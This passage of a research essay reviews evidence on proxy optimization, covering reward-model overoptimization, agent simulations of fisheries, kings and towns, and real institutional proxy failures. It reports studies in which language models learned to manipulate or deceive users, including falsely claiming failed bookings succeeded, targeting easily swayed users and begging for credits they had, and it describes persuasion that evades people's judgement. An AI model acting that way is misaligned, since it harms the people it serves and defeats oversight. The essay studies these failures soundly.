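These curves help us estimate whether a proxy fails in extreme states, but not whether an AI would push the world into such states, because the researchers decide how hard to optimize. The answers are extreme mainly because they score far higher on the proxy than ordinary ones. Some are also unprecedented, because they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. None is at the limit of what is feasible, since a bad answer doesn't use up land or energy that people need for something else. Each task also ends after one answer, so mistakes can't build up as they could if an AI governed for decades.

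The gold score is also an imperfect measure of true value. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can differ from what people want, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same people's feedback might score the same trick highly, so both the proxy and gold scores would rise while true value stayed flat. The two models may also share errors because developers build them in similar ways.

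The experiments could therefore miss some of the harm. They could also exaggerate it, because a gold model might underrate strange answers that people would like. The experiments are good evidence that optimizing one learned measure can lower the score on a better one, but weaker evidence about how much people would lose.

### Newer methods and more data

Training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the better score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

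The effect of an imperfect proxy depends heavily on which answers it misjudges. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that reversed the order of the best answers with proxies that reversed the order of the worst. Misranking the best answers did little harm under light optimization, but as KL divergence grew, the optimized model won far fewer comparisons.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and a proxy ranks answers correctly up to 0.9 but in reverse order above that. The answer it ranks highest then has a quality of 0.9, which is still very good. If the reversal starts at 0.5, the highest-ranked answer has a quality of only 0.5. Errors about the worst answers hardly matter, because a strong optimizer avoids those answers. A governing AI's proxy would need to be most accurate about the best possible futures, which people have had the least opportunity to judge.

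More human judgements could improve that accuracy, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached by selecting from up to 8,192 answers. This peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

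Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 produced a gain, and repeating that gain would take about 1.2 billion comparisons if the formula kept holding. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well and implies 150 million. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but a governing AI could not make its proxy much safer only by consulting twice as many people.

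Aouad and colleagues also derived how far developers should optimize, measured by KL divergence. They assume that true rewards are normally distributed, and find that the right KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing it by only about 2.3. In their experiments, they selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written and didn't train a new model, so the results don't show what a system might learn to do during training.

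### Measuring the tails

The theorem on catastrophic Goodhart applies when errors are heavy-tailed. To find out whether real reward models meet this condition, Kwa and colleagues examined a model with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used three kinds of input:

- *Random sequences.* They generated 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The small model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous, because one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail, although another test was consistent with a light one.
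- *Sequences written by a model.* Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences from the language model Llama 7B-chat also looked roughly normal.
- *Sequences found by search.* Random samples seldom include extreme cases, so an algorithm searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.2, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Making Llama produce it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Selecting the best of 1.7 million answers would use about the same divergence.

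These results are mostly consistent with light-tailed rewards, which suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. If the error X had a heavy upper tail and were independent of the true value V, the proxy score U would also have a heavy upper tail. But U can also be light-tailed when V and X are both heavy-tailed and cancel each other out. Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice.

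Very large errors in a proxy reward could be less unusual in government. Suppose an AI scores policies from −5 to 5, and a rare policy starts a war that lowers true value to −1,000. The score can't go below −5, so it overstates the policy's value by at least 995, and people who looked only at the scores would find nothing extreme.

The samples are also small compared with the number of options a powerful AI might consider. Something that never happens in 16,000 samples could still happen about once in 5,000 on average. An AI that considered a billion plans would then come across it about 200,000 times.

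Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee safety. Kwa and colleagues had proved that independent, light-tailed errors prevent overoptimization, yet the gold scores in the 2022 experiments fell. They think the scores probably fell because error depends on value, since the features that fool a reward model also make answers worse. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones they tested.

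Later measurements support the first explanation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used problems with checkable answers, so it didn't need a gold model to determine which were right. Reward models scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem and language model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

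Suppose half of all answers are correct. The rewards of correct answers are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong answers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Minimum reward | Share of passing answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 7% |

Mild selection helps, but strong selection picks almost only wrong answers, even though all the rewards are light-tailed. Someone who checked only the average scores, or only the shape of the tails, would not expect this failure.

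A test can also end before the harm appears. *Whether or Where?* (2026) used artificial data with known errors in the reward and selected from up to 512 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, true reward always started to fall at some point if the errors had very heavy tails, but never did if they were normally distributed. With one mildly heavy-tailed distribution, true reward was still rising at 512 candidates, although theory implies that it must eventually fall.

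In that case, the gain from selection eventually fades in proportion to n^(−1/30), a factor that is still 0.81 at n = 512. The equivalent factor for the heaviest-tailed errors is 0.08, which the mild distribution would need about 3 × 10³² candidates to reach. A decline this slow might never matter in practice, but if it did, the test could not have revealed it.

The same difficulty affects an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who added heavy-tailed noise to a proxy reward. The gold score kept rising with the proxy throughout the range they tested, so either the method was robust or the range was too narrow to include the peak.

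Developers could estimate how heavy a reward's tail is as they select answers and adjust the selection accordingly, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes. This requires estimating one number instead of a whole distribution, so it needs far fewer samples. But that number describes the reward, and as the war example shows, the reward's tail can look harmless even when the tail of its error does not.

### Refreshing the reward model

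In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect new judgements of a model's latest answers, retrain the reward model on them, and optimize the model again. Of all these experiments, those on iterated RLHF come closest to testing whether people could keep a governing AI doing what they want by repeatedly correcting its proxy.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what this would achieve. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and each new reward model is as good as the first, the gold score is

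R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

After k rounds, the highest possible gold score would be k times what one round can achieve, so four rounds would quadruple it. The researchers expected this prediction to fail after some number of rounds, but didn't know how many.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters, using proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters again stood in for people and judged answers to 1,000 instructions in each round.

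After only one round, the gold score fell below its starting level once KL divergence passed about 200. It stayed above that level when each round used a fresh reward model and restarted from the original language model. Training each new reward model on all the judgements so far, not just the latest ones, gave the best results. However, most methods gained little after three rounds, and none of the methods Wolf and colleagues tried eliminated overoptimization.

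Restarting was important. When training instead continued from the latest language model, the model overoptimized again in the second round. Its average gold score never rose above the starting level in the third or fourth round, even though the reward models had improved by then. Blending the latest model with an earlier version worked better on average but didn't fix the worst cases.

The predicted quadrupling assumed that each round would build on the one before, but that approach did worst in this experiment. Stopping each round sooner might have helped, because every round ran for a fixed number of steps even if the gold score had already peaked.

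For a governing AI, the need to restart is a serious problem. Its developers could restore an old copy of the AI, but nobody could return society to its earlier state, so the corrected AI would inherit whatever its predecessor had done, such as draining an aquifer or closing the universities that trained its critics. Fresh judgements would help most if they arrived before much of the damage was done.

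### Feedback that a system can influence

The gold model in these experiments applied a fixed standard that the language model could not change, but people are easier to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training and behaved well in nearly all the settings before the experiment.

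Other language models played the users, who discussed personal problems, booked travel, asked for advice about risky actions, or talked about politics. Some users approved of harmful answers. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. It also learned to respond to failed bookings by claiming they had succeeded or by talking the user out of travelling.

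Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users in the personal-problems setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from background information and treated the other 98% appropriately. A governing AI that aimed for high average approval might likewise serve most citizens well while harming those whose approval was easiest to win by bad means, and surveys of the whole population could easily miss the harm.

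The remedies tested were only partly effective. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it made the model score higher on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from making them, which is harder to detect.

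The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce manipulation when feedback rewards it, but not how often real feedback does so. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward manipulation, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues think paid evaluators are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge it. A governing AI, however, would know a great deal about the people judging it.

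### Persuading the people who judge

Current AI systems are also very good at changing real people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged nearly 19,000 text conversations with about 7,000 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with an unrelated conversation, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by about 8 more points, and AI moved them by about 13 more.

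In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, while talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

People were poor at noticing when a persuader misled them. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. If citizens had to judge a governing AI by its own account of its work, their confidence in that account would be weak evidence that it was accurate.

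When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from about 13 points to 2. In the donation experiment, its effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. People might therefore judge an AI more independently if they waited several months after it last tried to persuade them, but that would be difficult if a governing AI spoke to them every day.

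In the persuasion study, the researchers told the AI to persuade people, so the study measures its ability to influence them, not its tendency to try. The experiments with simulated users suggest how training could produce that tendency, but they used a much weaker model and no real people. The participants in the persuasion study were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and voters may be harder to persuade on matters that affect their own lives.

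When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about the same length and speed as a human's, it did lose its advantage. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. A legislature reviewing a governing AI could impose similar limits on its submissions, but the AI would still be as persuasive as the best human debaters in the study.

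## Simulations in which AI agents manage resources or govern

Researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated food supplies, fisheries, tax systems, shops and small towns to see how the agents behave over many decisions in a row.

### Keeping a level steady

Tasks that reward balance are a good test of whether an agent goes to extremes even when it has no reason to. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four such tasks, with 10 trials of 100 steps for each model.

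In the simplest task, each model had to keep a bodily level near a target by choosing how much to eat, while random changes pushed the level up or down. The model earned a point for each unit it ate. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. Both models mostly succeeded.

The models did much worse when managing two independent levels. In one trial, GPT-4o mini raised the second level by 15 units at step 31, then by 20, 25 and 30, and by step 99 it was adding 325. The level finished 10,978 units above its target of 100. At step 99, the model gained 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 in penalties.

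In another task, the models had to divide up to 10 units per step between two stores, each with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, then gave everything to the first store, which ended with 1,076 units against 154 in the second. By then, adding 10 units to the second store would have earned almost seven times as much as adding them to the first. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their results, but some trials still failed.

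The last task was to harvest food that regrew. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth, though it never exhausted the supply. GPT-4o mini took too little. In one trial it cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock was full, although it could have taken 5 at every step indefinitely.

Some trials stayed balanced to the end, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report what share failed. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the experiment, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that models usually did not recover once they had started to run away. They also warn against averaging the trials, because if a model neglects the first store in one trial and the second in another, the average looks balanced.

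### Goals, lost context or the set-up

Goodhart's law can't explain these failures, because the models' inputs included every reward and penalty that counted, and runaway maximization scored very badly. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several other causes without choosing between them. The models may copy their own recent actions, or fall back on maximizing when uncertain. Training may have taught them to add up separate goals, so that pursuing only one is often good enough. Long repetitive tasks may also shift their internal states towards erratic behaviour.

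In the runaway trial, GPT-4o mini seems to have been continuing a number sequence rather than maximizing consumption. It added five each time, but food was unlimited, so a model maximizing consumption could have named an enormous number at the start. Running out of memory probably didn't cause the failures, since the models had the rules and the full history in their context windows and failed long before the history filled them.

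The set-up probably made matters worse. The models could raise a level but not lower it, and random changes lowered it by only about one unit a step on average. GPT-4o mini would have had to eat nothing for roughly 11,000 steps to undo its mistake. The history also contained many earlier actions for a model to copy if it tended to repeat itself.

A governing AI could do great harm in this way without having extreme goals, for instance by raising a budget every year because it had raised it the year before, and better values would not fix that. But both models date from 2024 and were small even then, so the results are weak evidence about the systems people might one day trust to govern.

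### Sharing a fishery

In the GovSim simulations, several agents share a resource that regrows, such as the fish in a lake, and all of them lose if they take too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on three versions of this problem. Only the largest models sustained the resource, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between agents was a key to success. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeats the suspicion that the agents couldn't foresee the long-term results of their choices.

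Those agents had equal power, so the experiment is mainly a test of competition. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, came closer to testing a governing AI by making one agent a king. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, and the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. Ordinary agents can take up to $30 each. The king moves last and can take everything that remains. Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each game. These are the results for six of them.

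| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, equal agents | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, with a king | Average rounds with a king | Share of the remaining pool the king took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3.8 | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.0 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2.0 | 40% |
| o3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7.2 | 42% |
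| o4-mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.2 | 90% |

Most of the kings reduced their own earnings by taking too much. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If the other three agents take $15 each, $75 remains. A king that takes all of it earns $25 and ends the game. A king that takes $15 earns $20 and leaves $60, which doubles to $120 for the next round, so it can earn $20 every round and $240 in total.

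When Borah asked the models directly, all six scored at least 92% on questions that compared taking everything now with harvesting sustainably. GPT-4o mini also correctly chose a sustainable harvest in all 50 test questions, yet the kings it played emptied the pool almost at once. A good score on questions about restraint is therefore poor evidence that a model will show restraint when it has power.

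Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, had kings that destroyed the pool in every run, while Gemini 3.1 Flash, released in 2026, matched GPT-4o's perfect record. In the one GPT-4o run that Borah plots in detail, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. That is the best strategy by the king's own measure, because the last round has no future harvest to protect. The AI that kept wild land only for its pollinators would behave the same way.

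People also do badly with this kind of power. Borah adapted the game from a laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, in which adding a king damaged cooperation among human players. GPT-4o behaved most like the humans, while smaller models took three to four times as much. But the human groups played only one round, so they had no future harvests to lose.

### Writing laws under scarcity

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) simulates a fishery shared by five AI agents. They fish for up to 12 rounds, and any agent that can't cover its need of seven fish a round starves. In the governed version, the agents write laws as short computer programs, preview the effects, and vote. Rehm ran each condition 40 times, five times with each of eight models.

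When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that reached the end without anyone starving was 52.5% without laws and 75% with them, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Laws made almost no difference when the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28 of the 35 fish needed each round. The share was then 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

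Expelling one agent early could have saved the rest, because four agents need exactly 28 fish, and the agents often proposed laws to do this. But only 1.6% of these proposals passed when the preview named the agent who would be expelled. Rehm then replayed a single law under controlled conditions. It won 8% of votes when the preview named the agent and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. A legislature that reviewed a governing AI's proposals might similarly approve a drastic measure because its harms had not yet appeared.

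Rehm also tried three changes to the game with too few fish. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the success rate to 15%, which could have been chance. Giving the group a reserve of 100 fish raised it to 27.5%, and so did letting the models reason at length before acting. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the reserve kept all five members, while all eleven that succeeded with extra reasoning did so by removing members. The score counted only starvation as failure, so an AI optimizing it would have had no reason to prefer the groups that kept everyone.

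### Setting taxes and running shops

Hard optimization went well in an older experiment. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an AI planner to set income tax rates for four or ten simulated workers, who gathered materials, traded and built houses over ten tax years. The workers learned alongside the planner, and some found ways to lower their tax bills. In one four-worker world, the planner still achieved a 12% better trade-off between equality and productivity than a standard formula from tax theory.

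This planner's goal discouraged extremes. In one version, the planner maximized equality multiplied by productivity, so a perfectly equal society that produced nothing would score zero. The goal also included everything the researchers counted as welfare, so the planner could not raise its score by sacrificing welfare that the goal left out. The planner could change only tax rates. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to real economies, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), does not endorse its AI policies for actual policymaking.

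*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business over a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in what Backlund and Petersson call "meltdown" loops. As in the balance tasks, the failures did not clearly coincide with the model's memory filling up. They usually left the business neglected, even though a task that rewards accumulation might be expected to bring out a tendency to maximize.

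Later versions are more demanding. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor that lasts a simulated year, another in which several agents compete, and tests from 2026 set in online shops and a supermarket. Most of these tests judge agents mainly by how much money they end up with. If scores rose from one generation of models to the next, we would know that the models were getting better at accumulating money, but not whether they also treated suppliers and customers worse.

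### Crises and whole societies

Some simulations start close to disaster. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that frontier models reasoned in sophisticated ways during simulated nuclear crises. Because the designer supplies the rivals, the weapons and the dispute, such an exercise can test how a model behaves near an extreme state, but not whether the model would have brought the world there. Sophisticated reasoning also doesn't guarantee restraint, as the kings who emptied their pools showed.

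Agents can decide more for themselves in simulated societies. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days on a platform built by their company, Emergence AI. The agents had more than 120 tools and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. Every town had rules against theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mix of models.

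All the agents in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town survived, committed no recorded crimes and added 32 articles to their constitution. The Gemini 3 Flash agents also survived, but they kept committing crimes until the end. In the Grok 4.1 Fast town, violence and arson spread quickly and all the agents died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they never voted, failed to coordinate and also died. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

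None of the towns expanded. The agents could vote to create new agents and tools, but no town had more than ten agents at any time, and the five towns together added only two tools. Agents that wanted ever more resources or influence would have had a reason to add more. The extremes in this experiment were disorder and collapse, and nothing resembled a machine that turns everything into the one thing it is maximizing. However, the experiment lasted only fifteen days. Akkil and colleagues also used cheaper models and report one representative run for each town, though they say repeated runs were broadly similar.

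The Claude agents in the orderly town sometimes made false claims to get credits, which a count of crimes alone would have missed. Akkil and colleagues compared what the agents said with records of what they owned, and confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none while it still had some, the most in any town.

The agents' behaviour also depended on which other models shared their town. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town and in 0.4% in the mixed town. The rate for Claude agents rose from zero in the all-Claude town to 0.04% in the mixed town. Tests of a single model may therefore reveal little about a government made up of many interacting systems.

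*AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a larger society of agents that study, work and trade in a persistent world, with some steering by people. Activity stayed within bounds for longer, neither growing uncontrollably nor dying out, but commodity prices occasionally made enormous jumps. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, had a median of 137, compared with zero for a normal distribution. If a governing AI's proxy depended on prices like these, the proxy's errors could be heavy-tailed even in an economy that looked stable.

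### Whether language models maximize utility

The classic argument that an AI would push the world to extremes assumes an agent that consistently pursues a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for such consistency by testing whether language models' choices across many scenarios fit a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the model prefers. They report that the fit improves as models become more capable.

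Consistency alone doesn't make an agent go to extremes, because its goal can peak at a moderate level, as the proxy did at 30 units of farmland. We would also need to know whether a model's utility keeps rising as it gets more of something, and whether it acts on its stated preferences over many steps. GPT-4o mini, for example, could identify a sustainable harvest in a test and still empty the pool.

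Other results suggest that the preferences themselves are unstable. In one of Rehm's experiments, the share of votes that agents cast for their own removal varied from 2.5% to 91% depending on one sentence in the prompt. A fixed utility function could produce such a swing only if the sentence changed what the agents believed about their situation. Behavior also depends on how much freedom models have. Pihlakas and colleagues cite slot-machine experiments by Lee and others, in which models went bankrupt far more often when they could choose their own bets and targets.

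On this evidence, the language models in these experiments were not consistent maximizers, and many of their extremes were mistakes judged by their own rewards. Better models may stop making such mistakes. If they also act more consistently on their preferences, as the trend Mazeika and colleagues describe might suggest, accidental extremes would be rarer, and any remaining error in the models' values would matter more.

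### What a simulation leaves out

A collapse in a simulated fishery doesn't hurt anyone, so a model may treat the task as a game and act more recklessly than it would with real lives at stake. It may instead act more carefully because it suspects that someone is testing it. We can't tell from the simulation alone which is happening, and the answer could differ between models.

The simulated subjects also have little power to resist. Borah acknowledges that his game has no communication, punishment or coalitions, so the peasants can't warn the king, strike or depose him. Real people could, which might restrain an AI but might also give it a reason to weaken them first, something no king in this game needed to do. Rehm's voters can reject a law, but all five are copies of the model that wrote it, so they are likely to miss the same problems.

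Designers also decide in advance what can happen. In *SimCity* (2025), language models play households, firms, a government and a central bank, and choose from a list of operations the software provides. The government can tax and spend, but it can't replace the households with something that scores better. Other simulations allow free text and have a referee decide what follows. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), models play institutions such as a treasury and a parliament, and a "Game Master" resolves their actions and updates the world. If an agent in such a simulation tried something unprecedented, the outcome would be whatever the referee judged plausible.

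These worlds therefore all fail to meet Kovarik and colleagues' requirement that an AI be able to take apart almost everything around it. Borah's king can empty the pool, but he can't build a second one, breed a new kind of fish or turn the peasants' land into fish farms. The experiments can reveal a tendency towards extremes their designers anticipated, such as an empty lake or a dead town. An AI could avoid all of those and still push a real civilization into an extreme state that nobody had thought to simulate.

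## Observations of institutions and deployed systems that pursue measures

Governments, markets and technology companies pursue measures in the real world, where no designer decides in advance what can happen. None of them is a governing AI, so their records are evidence by analogy. For each case, we can ask whether pursuing the measure led to an unprecedented state, whether the measure failed there, and what stopped the pursuit.

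### A pattern across fields

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) compare cases from economics, ecology, neuroscience and public administration. In each, a "regulator" with a goal rewards or selects "agents" by a proxy for that goal. They call any divergence between the proxy and the goal, even a partial one, proxy failure. The pressure to diverge arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and can be raised in ways that don't serve the goal.

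A proxy can be gamed without anyone intending it. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and a naturalist once saw 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats. Reaching a teat quickly is a proxy for being healthy, and the newborns have exceptionally strong forearms. A weak infant that puts its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier rival that grew evenly.

Regulators still need proxies because they have limited time and can't observe most goals directly, foresee every consequence, or choose between options without ranking them. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, points out that journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information doesn't exist yet.

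Institutions have also found ways to cope with imperfect proxies. Many companies pay fixed wages instead of paying for measured performance, which in effect limits how hard their staff optimize. Economists have tried to explain this choice, and their models suggest that the more easily workers can distort a measure, the weaker the reward for it should be.

John and colleagues argue that failure is most limited when the regulators themselves face selection. Suppose a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, and the staff cut short calls that might have led to sales. The company loses money, which gives its managers a reason to change the target. If they don't, the company may go bankrupt. John and colleagues expect failure to be more persistent and far-reaching where regulators face few such constraints, as in some public institutions.

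Competition keeps a company's internal targets in line with profit, but this is an incomplete safeguard because profit is itself a proxy for what people want. A governing AI with authority over the whole world would have no competitor that could drive it out of business, so this protection would depend on people's ability to replace it.

What counts as a failure also depends on whose goal we consider. An artificial sweetener triggers taste receptors that evolved to detect energy-rich food, so the receptors fail at that function, but the sweetener works for people who want the taste without the calories. In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, a reply to John and colleagues, Pernu (2024) argues that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how broadly we view the system.

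### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague and offered rat catchers a reward for every dead rat. John and colleagues, drawing on the historian Michael Vann, report that deliveries grew exponentially over the following months while the number of rats underground seemed unchanged. The piles of dead rats became a nuisance, so officials began paying for tails instead. They also opened the scheme to the public, at one cent a tail.

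Residents delivered thousands of tails. People soon noticed tailless rats running through the city, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed. Some residents set up rat farms. When officials ended the scheme, people released their now worthless rats, and the city's rat population surged.

Hanoi's rat bounty drove deliveries of rat tails far above ordinary levels, but only that measure became extreme, since a city full of rats was nothing new. The measure failed because people gamed the reward, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

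The change from corpses to tails shows how correction can go wrong. Officials revised the proxy to solve an obvious problem, but the new proxy was further from their goal because a catcher can take a tail without killing the rat. Stopping the scheme then made matters worse because people had already farmed rats. The formal models of repeated correction assume that people replace a failing proxy with one that is better in some known respect, which these officials didn't do.

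A governing AI might exploit the proxy people use to steer it. It would also be steering millions of people with taxes, grants and targets that they might exploit. Even an AI with perfect values could therefore end up rewarding people for meeting a target in ways that defeat its purpose.

### Economic growth and the environment

Economic output has changed the physical world far more than any bounty. John and colleagues list GDP and profit as proxies for prosperity and wellbeing. Profitable firms expand and governments compete for growth, although no central planner maximizes world output.

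Economic output, as a proxy, has tracked much of what people want. World output per person has risen more than tenfold since 1820, and life expectancy has more than doubled. Over roughly the same period, atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 parts per million to more than 420. Ice cores show no level that high in the past 800,000 years, which is longer than our species has existed.

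Environmental scientists have proposed nine "planetary boundaries", limits on pressures such as climate change, biodiversity loss and fertilizer pollution. They think crossing these limits raises the risk of large and possibly irreversible damage. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research concluded in its *Planetary Health Check* (2025) that humanity had crossed seven of the nine.

Growth has therefore already taken the world into an unprecedented state. It is harder to say whether the measure has failed there. Crossing a boundary raises a risk, and much of the harm from today's emissions will come later, so people could be better off than ever now and still face losses later. Economists do agree that the proxy leaves out harm to third parties. A factory's profits, for example, don't reflect the damage its emissions do to people who neither own it nor buy from it. A carbon tax is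 meant to add that cost to the price.

Ozone depletion is one of the two planetary boundaries that humanity has not crossed. After scientists traced the damage to a small group of industrial chemicals, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Carbon dioxide has been much harder to control because most of the world's production depends on the fuels that emit it. A governing AI's policies could also become hard to reverse if much of the world's production came to depend on them.

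### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media platforms choose which posts to show largely by predicting what each person will click on, share, reply to or linger over. They use this engagement as a proxy for what people want to see. They make a separate selection for each of billions of users, which no newspaper or broadcaster has ever done.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well this proxy works. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the ten posts the platform's algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent posts.

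| Users' judgement | Difference |
|---|---|
| How angry the author was | +0.47 |
| How hostile the post was to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, but it chose political posts that people said they wanted less. For posts in general, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was a weak but not useless proxy for what they wanted.

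One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues tried this with the posts they had collected, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped posts from the reader's political opponents and posts hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A proxy that satisfies each user better might therefore still be bad for a democracy. The test was limited, however, because the researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from.

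In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither change affected how much people disliked the opposing party. The study covered a single period and does not show whether the effects last.

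The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. Switching off a system doesn't undo the choices people made while it was running, so experiments that only switch an algorithm off could find no effect even if it had already changed people's views. This may be why earlier studies of Facebook and Instagram found none.

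It seems possible to rank feeds better without greatly reducing how much people use them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, most of which favoured posts likely to bridge political divides. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so this offset roughly two and a half years of growth. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X.

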